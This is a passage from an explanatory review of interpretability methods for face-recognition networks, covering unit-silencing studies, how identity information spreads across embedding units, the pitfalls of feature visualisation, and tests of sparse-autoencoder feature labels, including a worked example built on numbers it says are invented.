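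ImageNet has no face category, so the losses appeared in other categories. Several dog breeds were among the worst affected, along with "seat belt" and "cradle". Photographs of seat belts and cradles often contain people, and the classifier had probably learned to treat a face as a clue to the object. The experiment shows that the classifier relied on the face-selective units to name these categories, but not whether the units were detecting the dogs' faces or their fur.

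Prince and colleagues also did not match their random control groups in activity, only in number of units. Silencing these random groups did not produce the same uneven losses, but scene units probably respond weakly to dogs, so silencing them would remove little from the network's response to a dog. The more strongly a category activated a group of units, the more accuracy the network lost on that category when the researchers silenced the group, with an average correlation of −0.57. They take this as evidence that strong activation indicates functional importance. That is reasonable in a network where only positive responses pass to the next layer, but a better comparison would have used units that were as active on dogs as the face units but not selective for faces.

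A feature's match with brain responses also doesn't show whether the model uses it. In the short paper *Representation with a capital ‘R’*, Prince, Alvarez and Konkle predicted the responses of one person's fusiform face area from the same layer of AlexNet in two ways. One allowed positive and negative weights on every unit, and the other allowed only a few positive weights. Both predicted new responses about equally well, but their most heavily weighted units had quite different roles in the network. When the researchers silenced the 1% of units with the largest weights in each version, the two sets of performance losses across the 1,000 ImageNet categories correlated at only 0.149. With the few positive weights, several of the worst-affected categories had images containing faces, such as "trombone" and "balance beam". With the unrestricted weights, the worst-affected categories included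 "container ship" and "pole".

### Units that prefer one person

*Face identity coding in the deep neural network and primate brain* reports the most detailed silencing experiment on identity. The researchers showed ten photographs of each of 50 celebrities to a VGG-16 network trained on faces. They called a unit identity-selective if its average response differed significantly between the celebrities (*P* < 0.01). Some of these units responded distinctively to one celebrity and others to several.

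Identity-selective units appeared in every layer. The researchers suggest that those in the early layers may be responding to contrast, wrinkles or colourful make-up, which are enough to separate some celebrities. Ten photographs of one actress may share all three, so a unit can meet this definition of identity-selective without responding specifically to identity.

The researchers then silenced units throughout the convolutional layers:

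| Units silenced | Effect on identification |
|---|---|
| 10% at random | small loss, mostly in later layers |
| 30% to 50% at random | large loss in later layers |
| 70% to 90% at random | identification fails |
| All single-identity units | like 10% at random |
| All multiple-identity units | less than for single-identity units |
| Both kinds | like 30% at random |

Silencing either kind of unit alone did little, which suggests that each can compensate for the loss of the other. But the comparison with random units does not show how much more important a single-identity unit is than an ordinary one, because the effect also depends on how many units the researchers silenced, which varied by layer, and on how active those units were.

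The accuracy also seems to come from a separate classifier trained on each layer's responses, not from the network's own answer. If so, the experiment measures how much a decoder can still read out after the damage, which is the second of the three claims. It still gives some evidence about what the network uses. Damage to early layers reduced what a decoder could read from later ones, so the later layers must have depended on at least some of the silenced units.

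### What one unit says about a person

*How much* a single unit can say about identity is clearer from work on the final embedding. Parde, Hill and colleagues (2020), in *Single Unit Status in Deep Convolutional Neural Network Codes for Face Identification*, took the 512-number embeddings of 22,357 images of 3,531 people and kept only a few randomly chosen units. They measured the area under the curve, where 0.5 is chance:

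| Units kept | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
| 512 | about 1.0 |
| 16 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.72 |

The choice of which units to keep made little difference. Each unit contributed different, partial information, with 95% of the correlations between pairs of units below 0.17 in absolute value.

Single units do carry information about identity. All 512 separated people to a statistically significant degree, and differences between people accounted for 69% of the variance in the average unit's response. That figure is inflated because there were only about six images per person. Even a unit unrelated to identity would get about 16% (3,530/22,356) by chance. The usual correction lowers the 69% to about 63%, so roughly 37% of the variance comes from differences between photographs of the same person.

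A rough calculation shows why that is still too much variation for one or two units to identify anyone reliably. Suppose that two units vary independently along bell curves, and that we compare photographs by straight-line distance. If *w* is the share of variance within each person, the area under the curve is

1 / (1 + *w*) = 1 / 1.37 ≈ 0.73

This prediction is close to the measured 0.72. The same assumptions predict 0.82 for four units, and the measured value is 0.80. The population identifies people well because it combines hundreds of units that are each only moderately informative.

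Individual units carried much less information about other properties. The person's gender explained under 0.5% of the average unit's variance, and the angle of the head about 0.2%. Yet the whole embedding predicted gender correctly for 91.1% of images and the head's angle to within 7.35 degrees. Information about the angle was spread thinly across about half the units, so a researcher who inspected them one at a time might wrongly conclude that the embedding had lost it.

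Calling one of these units an "identity feature" is therefore true but uninformative, because the other 511 qualify too. The individual units may not even be meaningful, because rotating all the embeddings together changes every unit's responses but leaves the cosine similarities the same. For example, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) have a cosine similarity of 0.6. A quarter turn changes them to (0, 1) and (−0.8, 0.6), which also have a similarity of 0.6. A system that compares only cosines would make the same decisions before and after the rotation.

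Parde and colleagues found that identity, gender and viewpoint were more clearly separated across directions than across single units. When they ordered the main directions of variation from largest to smallest, identity was concentrated in about the first 150, gender between 150 and 200, and viewpoint after 200. Much of the viewpoint information can therefore be removed from an embedding without removing much about identity, which was not possible by silencing single units.

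### What the most activating pictures suggest

Researchers usually name a feature by looking at the photographs that activate it most, or at images made by feature visualisation, which starts from noise and adjusts the pixels to increase the feature's response. A complete face with eyes above a mouth suggests that the feature depends on form, while hair or skin with no facial layout suggests that it depends on texture.

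Top-ranked images and visualisations can both mislead. A feature for smooth skin or centred ovals could have the same top-ranked portraits as a feature for faces. In a visualisation, a sheet of repeated eyes may result from the procedure. Maximising a channel's average response over all positions favours repeating its preferred pattern across the whole image, even if that pattern is an eye with its parts in a specific arrangement.

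A single optimised picture can also leave out part of what a unit responds to. Suppose a unit's response is the larger of two numbers, 10 for a full patch of fur and 9 for a correctly arranged pair of eyes. The visualisation would show fur, but the unit would respond to people because of their eyes.

In vision transformers, the location of a strong response can also be misleading. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, point out that attention mixes information from the whole image, so the patch where a feature responds most may not contain what caused the response. They traced each response back to the patches that influenced it, then checked the result by inserting patches and measuring the feature again. One feature in a CLIP model looked like a detector of open mouths but also needed eyes and a nose, and they describe it as a "roaring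 face" feature.

That example favours a combination of parts over a local patch, but only shuffling the parts would show whether their arrangement matters.

### Features from sparse autoencoders

Many recent claims about face features concern directions found by sparse autoencoders. The autoencoder turns a layer's responses **x** into a longer list **z**, in which nearly all the entries are zero, and rebuilds the original from it:

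**x** ≈ *z*₁**d**₁ + *z*₂**d**₂ + … 

Each **d** is a direction in the layer, and each *z* measures how much of that direction a picture contains. Training adjusts both so that the sum of the directions, each multiplied by its *z*, is close to **x** while few *z* values are nonzero. The sum may also include a constant term. *SCOUT* applies this method to four face recognition models, turning each 512-number embedding into 8,192 features, of which about 32 are active per image on average.

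The reconstructions had an average cosine similarity of only 0.77 to 0.83 with the original embeddings. Squaring these figures suggests that the features miss roughly 31% to 41% of the embedding's squared length. *FaceMINT* (Rot, Jutreša and colleagues, 2025) had introduced an earlier library for the same purpose, which reached over 0.999 with far more features active at once. SCOUT was designed to have a compact dictionary of concepts, even if that meant less accurate reconstructions. But the missing part of the embedding could include some of what the model uses to recognise people.

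The features an autoencoder finds come without names. *Investigating the Interpretability of Biometric Face Templates Using Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) interprets features of face embeddings through the images that activate them most, and according to the SCOUT paper, labels in FaceMINT also rest largely on people looking at examples. SCOUT automates the naming. For the label "bald", CLIP scores each photograph against phrases such as "hairless head" and "thick hair", and the program takes the 1,024 highest- and lowest-scoring photographs. A feature's selectivity is the share of high-scoring photographs in which it is active minus the share of low-scoring ones. If it is active in 70% of the former and 5% of the latter, its selectivity is 0.65. The program keeps the ten most selective features, then discards any for which CLIP detects baldness in fewer than 80% of the 10,000 most activating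 images.

All these images are ordinary photographs, so the method has the same weakness as the selectivity index. A feature for a bright, smooth area at the top of the crop would also be active for most bald people, and a feature for older men might be too.

SCOUT also tests its labels by adding a feature's direction to an embedding and using a second network to turn the result back into a picture. Strengthening the "bald" feature made CLIP rate the pictures as balder in all four face models. For four other concepts, two different decoders produced changes in the same direction. This is better evidence than a gallery of examples, but the decoders were also trained on ordinary photographs. If the feature actually responded to a bright patch above the eyes, a decoder could still produce a bald head, because such a patch usually appears with one.

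In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) also report that closely related categories reveal features that mix several properties, and that the most activating images and regions fail to explain these features. They decrease and increase one feature, decode both versions into images and compare them. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also treats a feature's interpretation as a hypothesis to be tested with controlled experiments.

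General scores of a feature's consistency cannot replace such experiments. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses a separate image encoder to score features and finds that larger dictionaries contain more high-scoring features. But the encoder would represent portraits as similar whether the feature that grouped them responds to faces or to skin. No one yet seems to have tested a sparse autoencoder's "face" or "identity" label on the controlled images that vision scientists use, such as scrambled faces, matched objects, or 3D heads with exchanged surfaces.

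SCOUT's edits to face embeddings hardly affected face matching. Before the edits, the four models missed 0.20% to 0.33% of true matches on LFW, at a threshold that accepts 1% of different-person pairs. SCOUT then pushed one embedding in each pair strongly along a feature's direction, and repeated this for every feature. The most harmful edit raised the miss rate by 0.50 percentage points.

The test is too easy to show that the models encode baldness, glasses and thousands of other properties without using them. If a direction is unrelated to the person, this push reduces the similarity between the old and new embeddings to 1/√2, or 0.71. A same-person similarity of 0.71, the average that Leroy and colleagues measured for one ArcFace model, would then fall to about 0.50. The similarity between different people averages near zero, so most true matches would survive a push in almost any direction,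 important or not. Pushing in random directions would have given a useful comparison. Removing the feature from both embeddings on a harder test set, or counting false matches, would test more directly whether the models use it.

### Removing a texture direction and an identity direction

To remove a direction **d** of length 1 from an embedding **x**, subtract the part of **x** that lies along it:

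**x**′ = **x** − (**x** · **d**) **d**

If **x** is (3, 4) and **d** is (0, 1), the result is (3, 0). Suppose that a researcher has one direction labelled "skin texture" and another labelled "identity", and removes each in turn before matching faces. The test uses ordinary photographs and rendered faces that all have the same skin, brows and lips but keep their own shapes. A third test asks whether the skin in a photograph is freckled or smooth. All the numbers are invented, and chance is 50% throughout:

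| Direction removed | Ordinary photographs | Faces with identical skin | Freckled or smooth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 85% | 90% |
| Random, equally active | 94% | 84% | 89% |
| Skin texture | 80% | 84% | 55% |
| Identity | 70% | 62% | 88% |

On ordinary photographs, removing the texture direction lowers accuracy by 14 points more than removing the random direction, so the model was using the texture direction to match people. When all the faces have the same skin, removing it lowers accuracy no more than removing the random direction. This fits the label, because a direction that follows only skin texture has nearly the same value for all those faces and cannot help tell them apart. If the direction had also followed jaw shape, removing it would have lowered accuracy on those faces too.

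Removing the identity direction lowers matching accuracy on both kinds of faces, by 24 and 22 points more than removing the random direction does. The identity direction's usefulness therefore does not depend on differences in skin. If it had been a second texture direction, removing it would have lowered accuracy on the photographs but left accuracy near 84% on the controlled faces.

The results show a double dissociation, in which each removal harms a task that the other spares. Removing the texture direction ruins the judgment of skin (third column), while removing the identity direction leaves it almost intact. On the controlled faces, only removing the identity direction harms matching. The two face-matching columns would not be enough on their own, because the identity direction could simply be more important to everything the model does.

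In a real face embedding, removing one direction out of 512 would probably reduce accuracy by far less than 24 points, because Parde and colleagues found that identity is spread widely across the embedding. Researchers would have to remove a group of texture directions and compare the effect with that of removing random groups of the same size and activity. They should also measure how much the texture directions overlap with the identity directions. If a texture direction and an identity direction have a cosine similarity of 0.6, removing the first also removes 36% of the squared length of the second, so some of the loss attributed to texture would be a loss of identity.
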